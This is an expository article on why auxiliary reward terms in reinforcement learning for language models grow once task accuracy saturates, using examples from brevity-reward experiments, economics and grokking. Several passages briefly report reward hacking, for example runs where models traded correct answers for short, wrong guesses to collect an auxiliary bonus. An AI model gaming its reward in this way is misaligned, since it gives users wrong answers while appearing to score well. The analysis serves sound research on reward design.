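# How an auxiliary reward term can grow when the main objective saturates

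## What the reward terms are and what it means for one to grow

Reinforcement learning scores what a system does and adjusts the system so that later scores are higher. The score is called the reward, and designers often build it as a sum of terms. The performance term scores the task itself, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Any other term is auxiliary and may reward brevity, a tidy format, users' approval or trying unfamiliar actions. A fixed number, the weight, sets how much the auxiliary term counts relative to the performance term. Once the system performs its task about as well as it can, the performance term can't rise much further, so continued training can mainly raise the auxiliary term even though the weight hasn't changed.

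In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used math problems to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A right answer earned a point plus a bonus that grew as the answer got shorter, and a wrong answer earned no bonus. On the easiest problems of MATH-500, a standard test set, the model's accuracy was 97.7% both before training and after 1,200 training steps. Over the same steps, the average length of its answers fell from 2,814 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) to 603.

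Those numbers are harder to interpret because the weight on brevity changed during that run. A control rule raised it by 2% per step while accuracy held, doubling it every 35 steps up to a cap, and cut it by 5% when accuracy slipped. Lee and colleagues also ran a version with the weight fixed at 0.3. Between steps 400 and 1,000 of that run, accuracy on the whole of MATH-500 barely moved, from 88.6% to 87.8%, while the average answer shrank from 4,678 tokens to 2,571. The brevity bonus does not account for all of this shortening. In a run without it, the average fell from 5,553 tokens to 4,091 by step 1,000, about half of the fixed-weight run's drop from the same starting point. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that training often shortens answers without a length penalty, most visibly early on. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and when Lee and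 colleagues repeated the fixed-weight run with a different random seed, it collapsed, ending at 59.6% accuracy and 591 tokens.

### The weighted sum and how training follows it

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions or produces text. For a language model it consists of the probabilities that the model gives to each possible response *y* to a prompt *x*, and training adjusts those probabilities. The expected return of a policy is its average reward over prompts and over the responses it produces. With one auxiliary term, the reward for a single response is

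r(x, y) = P(x, y) + λA(x, y),

where P is the performance term, A the auxiliary term and λ the weight. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected return of a policy π splits in the same way:

J(π) = P(π) + λA(π).

In the fixed-weight run, a right answer has P = 1 and A = 1 − ℓ/L, where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. Both terms are 0 for a wrong answer, and the weight λ is 0.3. Excluding a separate point for correct formatting, a right answer scores 1.15 with 4,096 reasoning tokens and 1.225 with 2,048, while a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. A rule that adds the auxiliary term only when the performance term meets a condition is a gate. Many rewards have more terms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a typical reward for reasoning as five weighted terms (answer, reasoning process, format, safety cost, length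 cost) and advises that the answer term should usually dominate.

To raise J, policy-gradient training samples several responses to a prompt from the policy and scores them with the reward function. An update then makes the responses that score above a baseline more probable and the others less probable. A response's advantage is its score minus that baseline. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the current policy's expected reward on the same prompt as the baseline. Its exact value is unknown, so practical methods estimate it from the sampled responses.

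*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five sampled answers, three right and two wrong, where correctness is the only reward. The group's mean is 0.6, so a right answer is 0.4 above it and a wrong one 0.6 below. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) instead compares each response with the mean of the others, which here gives 0.5 for a right answer and −0.75 for a wrong one. GRPO, the algorithm used in many of the experiments on combined rewards, subtracts the group's mean and then divides by its standard deviation, a step known as group normalisation.

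### What designers want from an auxiliary term

P and A may both differ from what the designers want. Their true goal might be a tutor whose explanations help students, while P checks only the final answer and A only counts tokens. A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for part of the true goal but can diverge from it. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) restate a standard definition, under which a proxy reward is hackable if some policy has a lower proxy return than another but a higher true return. They apply this definition to the combined reward, so P and A can each measure something worthwhile while their sum still ranks two policies in the wrong order.

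An auxiliary term may measure something worth having in itself, so its growth does not prove that a proxy has gone wrong. Long answers take more computing power, money and time, and Arora and Zanette trained for brevity for those reasons. Their 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on GSM8K, a set of easy word problems, at similar accuracy. On the harder MATH problems it used 30% fewer tokens and lost one point of accuracy, and on the AIME 2024 competition problems it used 16% fewer and was slightly more accurate. Token count measures computing use almost directly, but it is a much looser measure of clarity. The same formula can therefore be a goal in itself or a proxy, depending on why the designers included it.

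Some designs reward the second aim only where the model already performs well. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a brevity reward that applies only to problems on which the model's average accuracy reaches a threshold, on the reasoning that people prefer the shorter of two reliably correct answers. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar length penalty, which applies only when the share of successful attempts at a prompt exceeds a set level, so the model can explore for longer on hard prompts. For some coding tasks, Xiaomi's developers also multiply the test result by scores for the quality of the code and the working method, so the model can still learn from a group in which every program passes its tests. In designs like these, the auxiliary term is meant to grow after performance saturates.

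The effect of a length penalty seems to depend on when it is introduced. In an experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a length penalty with weight 0.4 produced an accurate and fast model when training started from a late checkpoint, from which ordinary reward training could reach 100% test accuracy. The same penalty made training fail when it started from an earlier checkpoint that had not yet learned to get answers right at moderate length.

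An auxiliary term can also be a training aid, which designers value only for its effect on performance. *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) adds an incentive meant to help a model learn auxiliary constructions, the extra lines that make a geometry problem tractable. In a pilot study on a small model, performance rose as the weight on this incentive increased to 0.2, peaked there at 7.50%, and fell at higher weights. A score of 7.50% is far from a ceiling, so saturation cannot explain the fall. The simpler explanation, which the paper also favours, is that an overweighted aid interferes with the main reward.

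Other reward terms, called regularisers, keep training stable. The most common is the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference policy. When *Ring-Zero* (2026) left it out, the text-generating software and the training software assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same text, and the reward crashed. If a reward term of this kind grows, the policy is moving back towards its reference, which may mean only that it has stopped learning anything new.

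### What counts as saturation

A reward term is saturated when further effort yields almost no gain in it. But the word "saturation" covers at least three conditions, which do not always occur together.

In the simplest sense, a reward term is saturated when it reaches its maximum. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by where a batch's average reward falls between the lowest and highest possible rewards. For example, a correctness term that gives 0 or 1 and averages 0.95 is 95% saturated.

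Learning can also stall well below the maximum score. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes raising a 7-billion-parameter model's limit from about 8,000 tokens per answer to 16,000. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% within about 500 steps and then leveled off, 38 points below the maximum. Raising the limit further produced a similar pattern, which suggests that the limit had been partly holding the model back. Wang and colleagues concede that their measure cannot detect this kind of stall, because it captures only nominal headroom, the distance to the upper bound, which training may be unable to use.

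A third condition concerns the samples. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, none of them scores above the baseline, and the reward doesn't indicate which to prefer. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that, for any given prompt, the size of the gradient (the direction and strength of the push on the model's parameters) is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the model and the length of its outputs, and the bound holds whether the expected reward is high or low. In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, they found many prompts whose responses earned low rewards with almost no variation, and reward training improved those rewards little.

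*Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the matching algebra for GRPO. Adding the same constant to every reward in a group raises the mean by that constant but leaves the standard deviation and the advantages unchanged. A correctness term is such a constant when every sampled answer satisfies it or none does.

If a reward is either 0 or 1 and the chance of success on a prompt is p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, about 0.1 when p is 0.99, and zero when p is 0 or 1. A term therefore loses its signal when it reaches its ceiling, but a missing signal can also mean that every attempt fails.

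Average accuracy does not show how much spread there is within each group. An accuracy of 62% could come from a model that solves every problem about 62% of the time, with wide spread in each group, or from one that always solves 62% of the problems and never solves the rest, with no spread in any group. Real runs mix the two. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the last 20 steps of one run, every response had reached the maximum in 16% of the mathematics groups. The performance term therefore gave no training signal for those prompts, though it could still guide training on others.

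### What counts as growth

The most visible kind of growth is a rise in the achieved value A(π), as when answers get shorter, formats get tidier or approval rises. A training curve plots this value, but alone it reveals little about the cause. In the accuracy-only run of Lee and colleagues, brevity improved although its weight was zero. In many of the runs of Li and colleagues, the rate at which responses earned the auxiliary reward climbed towards one while correctness collapsed, leaving performance far from its ceiling. One model answered a remainder problem with an incorrect eight-token guess.

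A different quantity is the auxiliary term's share of each training update. Before any normalisation, the advantage of a response is the sum of two differences,

(P − mean P) + λ(A − mean A),

and the share is how much of the whole comes from the second. Suppose the brevity bonuses of right answers to some prompt differ by a few hundredths of a point. While three of five sampled answers are right, differences of 0.4 and 0.6 in correctness swamp them. When all five are right, the first difference is zero for every answer and brevity makes up the entire advantage, with the same λ and the same spread of lengths as before. All of a small update is still a small update, unless group normalisation enlarges it.

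The effective weight is the number of points of P that one point of A can offset in the policy's actual update. It starts at the declared λ and rises if a designer or a control rule raises λ, as happened in the run that shortened easy answers from 2,814 tokens to 603. The method of Wang and colleagues deliberately changes effective weights by shrinking each term's weight as that term nears its upper bound. Normalisation can change effective weights even when λ stays the same. *APR* (2026) points out that in a group of uniformly correct answers, normalisation cancels the declared penalty coefficient.

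Only a change in effective weight alters how much of one term offsets a loss in the other. With the fixed-weight reward of Lee and colleagues, cutting the reasoning behind right answers from 4,096 tokens to 2,048 raises the reward for each from 1.15 to 1.225. The cut therefore raises the expected reward if the model loses fewer than about 6% of its right answers. This threshold stays the same throughout training, whatever the model's accuracy. The run that had held steady until step 1,000 was down to 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens by step 1,200. It had lost about 5% of the right answers it began with, and judging by those averages, the shorter reasoning still more than offset that loss at a weight of 0.3.

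## Why effort moves when the main gain shrinks

A fixed weight determines how much accuracy a system may give up for a shorter answer, but it doesn't alone explain why a system that improved at mathematics early in training should later mainly shorten its answers. The explanation rests on four premises: the reward adds the two terms at a fixed rate; P has diminishing returns, so each further unit of effort raises it by less than the last; A still has room to rise; and both terms draw on the same limited resource, such as the model's capacity, the number of training updates or the tokens in an answer. If all four hold, the total is highest when effort goes to P until the next unit would add more through A, and to A from then on.

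### A fixed budget of effort

A small example makes the switch exact. Let x be the effort spent on P, y the effort spent on A, and B the total available:

P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), A(y) = y, λ = 0.1, x + y = B.

The first unit of effort raises P from 0 to 0.63, the second to 0.86 and the third to 0.95, and P never quite reaches 1. Each unit of effort on A raises A by one point, which adds 0.1 to the total reward after weighting. After x units of effort on P, further effort on P adds reward at a rate of e^(−x) per unit. This rate stays above 0.1 until x = ln 10, about 2.30, where P = 0.90. Beyond that point effort adds more reward when spent on A, so all further effort goes there.

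| Budget B | Effort on P | Effort on A | Resulting P | A's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.86 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.30 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 42% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 7.70 | 0.90 | 77% |

The weight is the same in every row. In this example, effort on P stops when P reaches 1 − λ, so a weight of 0.05 would move the switch to P = 0.95 and a weight of 0.2 would move it to P = 0.80. With a budget of 10 and no auxiliary term, P would come within 0.0001 of its maximum, so the plateau at 0.90 is easy to mistake for the limit of what the system can do. P stops there because further effort raises the total reward more when it goes to the auxiliary term.

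Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, set out a general version with a fixed budget, any number of quality dimensions and diminishing returns in each. At the optimum, every dimension that receives effort has the same weighted marginal return. A dimension receives nothing if even its first unit of effort would return less than that, as with A in the top row of the table. Wang and Huang claim only that an AI system behaves as if it solved this problem. They suggest testing this assumption by varying the system's budget and how much of it a unit of each kind of effort uses, then checking whether the system's use of tokens stays consistent with some single objective. The model describes only the best split of effort, which training may take a long time to reach, if it reaches it at all.

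### What changes without each premise

Suppose the reward multiplied the terms instead of adding them. A would then be worth more the higher P was, and the best split would satisfy y = e^x − 1. With a budget of 4, P would get 1.31 units, and with a budget of 10 it would get 2.18. Multiplication removes the cut-off, so effort on P keeps growing with the budget, but it grows slowly, and P ends up lower than under the sum in both cases (0.73 and 0.89). Under strict priority, where A only breaks ties between policies with equal P, A would get no effort in this example, because more effort on P always raises P slightly.

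If P instead had constant returns of 0.2 per unit, it would beat A's 0.1 and take the whole budget until it reached its maximum of 1, after five units. A score with an upper bound can't keep rising at a constant rate, so diminishing returns are hard to avoid in the long run for a correctness reward. Early on, though, returns can increase. Suppose P stays at 0 until it has received two units of effort, then jumps to 1. With a budget below 2, all effort goes to A, since none of it could raise P. At exactly 2, it all goes to P, and anything above 2 goes to A. Effort can therefore go to A either because P has reached its maximum or because the available effort can't raise it. The length penalty that wrecked training from an early checkpoint looks more like the second case.

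The assumption that A can still rise mainly affects how far effort shifts. If A stopped rising after 1 unit of effort, any effort beyond that limit would go to P. A budget of 4 would put 3 units into P and 1 into A, and a budget of 10 would put 9 into P and 1 into A. If A instead had the same curve as P, A(y) = 1 − e^(−y), the first 2.30 units would go to P and the rest would be split equally. A budget of 10 would then put 6.15 units into P and 3.85 into A, with P at 0.998. A split as lopsided as the one in the table requires an auxiliary term whose returns diminish more slowly than the task's.

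The premise that both terms draw on a shared resource may be the one that most often fails in real systems. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analysed networks that learn several prediction tasks by minimising a weighted sum of errors. When a linear network's shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task reaches its own best result at once, whatever the weights. They say the same holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough. In a narrower network the tasks compete. These networks learn from labelled examples rather than rewards, so only the logic carries over. If there is enough of the resource for both terms, A can rise after P has levelled off without taking anything from P.

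Whether the terms compete probably depends on what A rewards. Putting the final answer in the required tags takes a few tokens and need not disturb the reasoning. Brevity competes with correctness once the model needs all the remaining tokens to answer correctly, but until then responses can get shorter without becoming less accurate, as they did on the easiest MATH-500 problems.

### The economic precedent

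*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out this logic for employees. In its model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission proportional to each noisy signal of that effort. The worker chooses all the effort levels at once, at a personal cost that rises ever more steeply. The worker dislikes risk, and the employer is indifferent to it. In the version closest to the fixed budget, the worker's cost depends only on the total attention supplied, so more attention to one task makes attention to every other task more costly.

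A worker will divide effort between two tasks only if extra effort on each pays the same. Suppose an owner hires a contractor to remodel a house and can observe whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those unmeasured qualities, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would lead the contractor to focus only on finishing on time. This result assumes that workers will do some work, up to a limit, without extra pay. A policy trained on rewards has no obvious counterpart to that willingness, except perhaps habits left over from earlier training.

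Their model of personal business at work is even closer to the budget example. The employer's task pays a constant commission per unit of attention, while each private errand has diminishing returns. The worker pursues an errand until its marginal return falls to the commission rate, then gives the remaining working time to the employer. The time spent on an errand depends only on the commission rate, just as x = ln 10 depends only on λ. P corresponds to the errands and A to the paid job, which is the reverse of what one might expect. One difference is that the worker chooses how much to work in total, whereas B is fixed.

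*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the economic lesson to reward design. Someone who asks a robot for coffee also wants it to avoid hurting people in the break room, but rewarding it only for the coffee may make it worse at avoiding harm. Wang and Huang make a similar argument about any dimension of quality that an evaluation doesn't cover. They prove that such a dimension never gets more effort than the designer would choose, and gets strictly less when every dimension gets some effort. Neither argument depends on saturation, because an agent can neglect an unrewarded task from the start of training. In the sum P + λA, by contrast, both terms are rewarded, and effort shifts toward A as the returns to P fall.

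### How much performance the shift can cost

The fixed-budget example lost a tenth of P. A short argument limits the loss in general. Let θ0 be the policy that maximises P alone, and θλ the policy that maximises P + λA. No policy has a higher sum than θλ, and that includes θ0:

P(θλ) + λA(θλ) ≥ P(θ0) + λA(θ0).

Rearranging the terms gives

P(θ0) − P(θλ) ≤ λ(A(θλ) − A(θ0)).

The performance lost can't exceed the weighted auxiliary reward gained. The proof uses only the first of the four premises, that the reward adds the terms at a fixed rate, so the bound holds whatever the shapes of P and A and whether or not they share a resource.

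With λ = 0.05 and A between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.05, so measured performance loses at most 5 points. The actual loss is often smaller. In the example with a budget of 10, the inequality allows a loss of 0.77, but P falls by only 0.10. Both sides are averages over prompts, so a loss of 5 points could mean slightly worse results on every prompt or complete failure on one in twenty.

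Even with a small weight, the auxiliary term A can outweigh the main reward P if A has no bound. Suppose P is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty is 0.001 per token. A right answer of 2,010 tokens scores 1 − 2.01 = −1.01, while a wrong guess of 10 tokens scores −0.01. The right answer's 2,000 extra tokens lower its score by 2 points, twice the range of P, so the wrong guess scores higher. Whether A can outweigh P depends on how the weight multiplied by the range of A compares with the range of P.

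When that product is small, large harm must have another cause. The effective weight may have changed, as it can under group normalisation, so that training no longer follows the declared sum. The true goal may include something that P does not measure, such as clarity or performance on prompts unlike those in training, and the inequality does not limit losses there. Or training may have stopped short of the maximum of the sum by some amount ε, which raises the possible loss of performance by the same ε. The only other way for a term with a small weight to do large damage is for A to be unbounded.

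In the collapsed run from the brevity experiments, training seems to have missed the maximum reward. A right answer earned at most 1.3, formatting aside, so at the run's 59.6% accuracy the average reward was at most 0.775, however short the answers were. The run with the other seed earned at least 0.878 at step 1,000 from correctness alone. These accuracies come from test problems, and the two policies could in principle rank differently on the training problems, but the gap is wide. The brevity bonus may have helped to start the collapse, but it can't have made up for the reward lost.

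### When a weighted sum jumps between extremes

A policy that maximises the sum also has the highest P of any policy with at least as much A, because a policy with more P and no less A would have a higher sum. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* shows the same for weights, or multipliers, in almost any allocation problem. A solution found this way is a true solution, but some problems have solutions that the method never finds. With two reward terms, the method can miss policies that compromise between them.

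Suppose a model can follow only three policies, with thorough, medium or terse answers.

| Policy | P | A | Sum at λ = 0.39 | Sum at λ = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Terse | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.890 | 0.910 |

Raising the weight λ from 0.39 to 0.41 changes the optimal policy from thorough to terse, and P drops from 0.90 to 0.50. The medium policy is never optimal, because it beats the thorough policy only when λ is above 0.67 and the terse policy only when λ is below 0.29.

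We can plot each policy as a point, with P on the horizontal axis and A on the vertical axis. Policies with the same sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ, and maximising the sum means moving that line outwards until it touches the last attainable point. The outer edge of the attainable points is the Pareto front, where neither term can rise unless the other falls. If the attainable set is convex and its edge bulges outwards, changing λ tilts the line and moves the point of contact along the edge. If the edge has a dent, the line touches points on either side of the dent but never the policies inside it.

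*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for why weighted sums reach every part of the front only when it is convex. It also explains that even on a convex front, evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results because each weight corresponds to a slope of the front. In the fixed-budget example, with a budget of 4, raising λ from 0.02 to 0.10 moves 1.6 units of effort to A, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 moves less than 0.1. A designer who tries a few evenly spaced weights could easily miss the range where most of the change happens.

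The optimum can jump even if λ doesn't change. If λ stays at 0.40 and training raises the accuracy of the terse policy from 0.49 to 0.51, the terse policy's total reward passes that of the thorough policy. P at the optimum then falls from 0.90 to 0.51, although no policy has become worse. The limit on lost performance still applies, and it allows a fall this large only because λ is large. At λ = 0.05, a jump between optima could lower P by at most 5 points, provided that A stays between 0 and 1. Training in small steps might also stay with thorough answers and never reach the higher-reward policy.

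In reinforcement learning, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) demonstrated the problem in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* and provided three test environments with known fronts. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* limits their result to deterministic policies, which linear weights can't find if the policies' expected returns lie in a dent in the front. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, also report that combining objectives into one score often approximates the front poorly. The narrow networks of Hu and colleagues have a similar gap. In their three-task example, no set of weights reaches the solution that balances the tasks, which lies in a valley of the front.

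The word "deterministic" matters because language models sample their responses from a distribution. A model that gave thorough answers half the time and terse ones otherwise would average P = 0.70 and A = 0.50, which is better than the medium policy on A and equal on P. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) cites a proof that the attainable values form a convex set when all stationary policies are included, meaning all rules, random ones among them, that depend only on the current state. But mixing only fills the dent with a straight edge. At λ = 0.40 the thorough policy, the terse policy and all their mixtures tie, and at any other weight one of the two extremes scores highest, so the best policy still jumps from one extreme to the other. A tutor that gives terse answers half the time also may not be the compromise its designers wanted. Over a large set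 of prompts the averages would probably change more smoothly, because the switch would come at different weights for different prompts.

Rewards that aren't weighted sums can select a policy in a dent in the front. Tchebycheff scalarisation, for example, scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from a target. With a target of 1 for both terms and weights of 0.7 on P and 0.3 on A, the largest shortfalls are 0.30 for the thorough policy, 0.21 for the medium one and 0.35 for the terse one, so the medium policy wins. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found a smoothed form of this rule more robust than weighted sums on dented fronts, though it still had trouble where the front was also broken into separate pieces. Such rewards also make learning harder. As *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* points out, many reinforcement learning methods compute an episode's value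 by adding up the rewards of its steps, and a non-linear score of the totals can't be computed that way.

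## How the balance of a training update changes near the ceiling

Each update moves the policy a small step in the direction that raises the expected return fastest, rather than straight to the best split of effort. As performance improves, that direction depends more on the auxiliary term.

### The auxiliary term's share of the gradient

Suppose a policy network chooses between two outcomes and answers correctly with probability p. The network computes a score, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability. The score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. A small increase in the log-odds raises p by about p(1 − p) times that increase, so p(1 − p) is the gradient of p with respect to the log-odds. This gradient shrinks as p approaches 1 because few wrong answers remain to turn into right ones.

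Suppose the policy also ends an answer with a summary with probability q = 0.5, and each summary earns an auxiliary reward weighted by λ = 0.05. If a separate score controls whether the policy adds a summary, the weighted gradient of A is λq(1 − q) = 0.0125.

| Success rate p | Gradient of P | Weighted gradient of A | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.0125 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0125 | 12% |
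| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0125 | 56% |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0125 | 93% |

The two gradients are equal when p is about 0.987. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so the auxiliary term also makes up 56% of the update when the policy succeeds only 1% of the time.

The third column is constant. Under plain gradient ascent, where each step is the gradient times a fixed learning rate, the model therefore learns to add summaries no faster at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, even though the summary term makes up a larger share of the update.

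A's growth slows from the start, but a training curve can still make it look as if A takes off late, because A grows much more slowly than P. If p and q both start at 0.5 and follow this gradient, q reaches only 0.54 by the time p reaches 0.90. Getting p from 0.90 to 0.99 then takes about seven times as long as getting it from 0.5 to 0.90, and q rises to 0.77 in that time. Most of A's growth therefore comes after P has nearly levelled off. The two terms don't compete here either, since each has its own score.

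The auxiliary term has a ceiling too. If q is also 0.99, the term's weighted gradient falls to 0.0005 and its share of the update returns to 5%. If every response has a summary, the auxiliary reward contributes nothing to the update, just as correctness contributes nothing when every answer is right.

An appendix to *Goldilocks RL* applies this to auxiliary rewards that settle at a constant during training. Its proof treats the auxiliary reward as a function of the training step only, so it doesn't cover a term whose average has settled but which still varies between responses. For example, a brevity bonus might average 0.6 for a thousand steps and still favour the shorter of two answers to every prompt, so it would still affect the advantages.

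### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

Language models are usually trained with optimisers such as Adam rather than plain gradient ascent. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter with a steady gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether that gradient is 0.25 or 0.01.

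To see what rescaling can do, suppose the optimiser simply divides the whole gradient by its length, so that every step is equally long. At p = 0.5 the length is about 0.25, and the score for summaries moves by 0.05 of a step. At p = 0.99 the length is only 0.016, and the same score moves by 0.78 of a step. In absolute terms, the score moves almost sixteen times as fast, though λ and q are unchanged.

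Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so the result depends on whether the two behaviours share parameters. If summaries have their own parameters, Adam moves those at about full speed from the start, and the saturation of P makes no difference. Adam also largely cancels λ in this case, because a factor of 0.05 shrinks the gradient and the divisor equally. If the behaviours share parameters, the large gradients of P increase the divisor early in training, which keeps A's contribution small. As those gradients shrink, so does the divisor, and A's contribution grows.

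The two terms seem likely to share parameters in a language model, where most parameters affect many behaviours at once. But the divisor also contains sampling noise, and any noise that doesn't shrink with P will keep the steps smaller. The divisor also lags, because the running average of squares covers roughly the last 50 steps at one common setting and the last 1,000 at another.

It is hard to say how much this matters in a real run. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for how the reward approaches its plateau. The formula accounts for at least 91% of the variation in training reward across three models. It includes momentum, Adam's averaging of past gradients, but leaves out Adam's division by gradient size, so it gives no estimate of the speed-up.

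### Drift along equally good solutions

Once the gradient of P is practically zero, even a tiny auxiliary gradient can determine where the parameters go. Consider a model with two parameters, x and y, whose output is their product and should equal 1. Training minimises the loss

(xy − 1)² + μ(x² + y²).

With the signs reversed, the first part of the loss is a performance term, and the second is an auxiliary term with weight μ that rewards small parameters. Many pairs of parameters fit perfectly, such as 4 and 0.25, or 1 and 1. These pairs form a curve like the floor of a valley. The first part of the loss is flat along the floor and steep on either side, while the second part slopes gently along it.

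Under gradient descent in very small steps, the parameters change at the rates

dx/dt = −2(xy − 1)y − 2μx and dy/dt = −2(xy − 1)x − 2μy.

Multiplying the first equation by 2x and the second by 2y, then subtracting, cancels everything that involves the fit:

d(x² − y²)/dt = −4μ(x² − y²).

The imbalance between the parameters therefore decays at rate 4μ, however good or bad the fit is. With μ = 0.001 and a start at x = 4 and y = 0.25, the path looks like this:

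| Time | x | y | x² − y² | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 15.94 | 16.06 |
| 250 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 5.86 | 6.19 |
| 500 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.16 | 2.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 2.02 |
| 1,500 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 2.00 |

The product xy stays at or above 0.999 throughout, so a plot of the fit alone would show almost no change from time 0. The fit holds while everything else changes because, near the starting point, an error in the fit would shrink about 8,000 times as fast as the imbalance does.

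Much larger models can behave like this. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove it for a broad class of smooth losses as the penalty on parameter size becomes very small. The parameters first follow nearly the same path as they would without the penalty, until they reach the valley floor. After a time on the order of one over the penalty's strength, they drift along the floor towards a smaller norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters).

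In one test, a model trained on half the entries of a 20-by-20 table with a simple underlying structure had to fill in the rest. The training error was close to zero by about time 1, but the error on the missing entries stayed high until about time 100, when the norm began to fall. By about time 10,000, the model had recovered the original table.

The theorem is only about optimisation and doesn't guarantee better answers on new data. In an example from *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), a model with three parameters has to learn to add three numbers from a single training example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. It quickly fits the example, then drifts to the solution with the smallest norm, where all three parameters are 1. This solution happens to be addition. If the true rule had been "three times the first number", the example would have fitted it equally well, but the model would have drifted to the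 same solution and been wrong.

Drift also occurs without a penalty. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a few examples, so its steps are noisy. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) analyze how this noise moves the parameters along the valley floor in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* The noise knocks the parameters off the floor, and the slope brings them back. Because the valley bends and changes shape along its length, these fast movements don't quite average out and leave a small push along the floor. Nothing opposes the push, so its effect accumulates. With a learning rate of η, the effect becomes sizeable after about 1/η² steps, which is 10,000 steps at 0.01 and a million at 0.001.

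When the noise comes from random errors in the training labels, the drift reduces the valley's sharpness, which is the sum of its curvatures in all directions. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) also proves that such training settles where it would if the loss included a penalty on sharpness, even when it starts from a perfect fit. In the two-parameter example, the sharpness on the valley floor is 2(x² + y²), so label noise would lead towards equal x and y even with μ set to zero. A quantity that improves after the main term has saturated may therefore be one that nobody put into the objective. If answers get shorter under a reward for accuracy alone, this could be the reason, but there could equally be another cause.

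### Weight decay and grokking

The most closely studied case of late change after a perfect fit involves weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. (The "weights" here are the network's parameters, not λ.) In plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to the penalty μ(x² + y²) above. The training loss corresponds to the performance term, and this penalty corresponds to the auxiliary term. Neither term measures the true goal, which is accuracy on unseen examples.

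Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to infer the arithmetic from the table. When they trained it on half of the table, its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely changed for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. On a different task, composing permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried.

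Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay between fitting the training data and generalising to the size of the parameter norm. A network with large parameters has many ways to fit its training data, and most of them generalise badly. Once it has fitted the data, the training loss contributes almost nothing to the update, and weight decay of strength γ shrinks the norm in proportion to e^(−γt). If generalisation requires the norm to fall from w₀ to some critical value w_c, it takes a time of ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so reducing the weight decay to a tenth should make the delay ten times as long.

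One test of this trained a small network, with its usual starting parameters doubled, to imitate another network from 100 examples. The number of steps to 95% training accuracy didn't depend on weight decay, while the number to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. A transformer learning addition modulo 113 followed the same rule over roughly two orders of magnitude. When that transformer started with smaller parameters whose norm was held fixed, training and test accuracy rose together and grokking almost disappeared.

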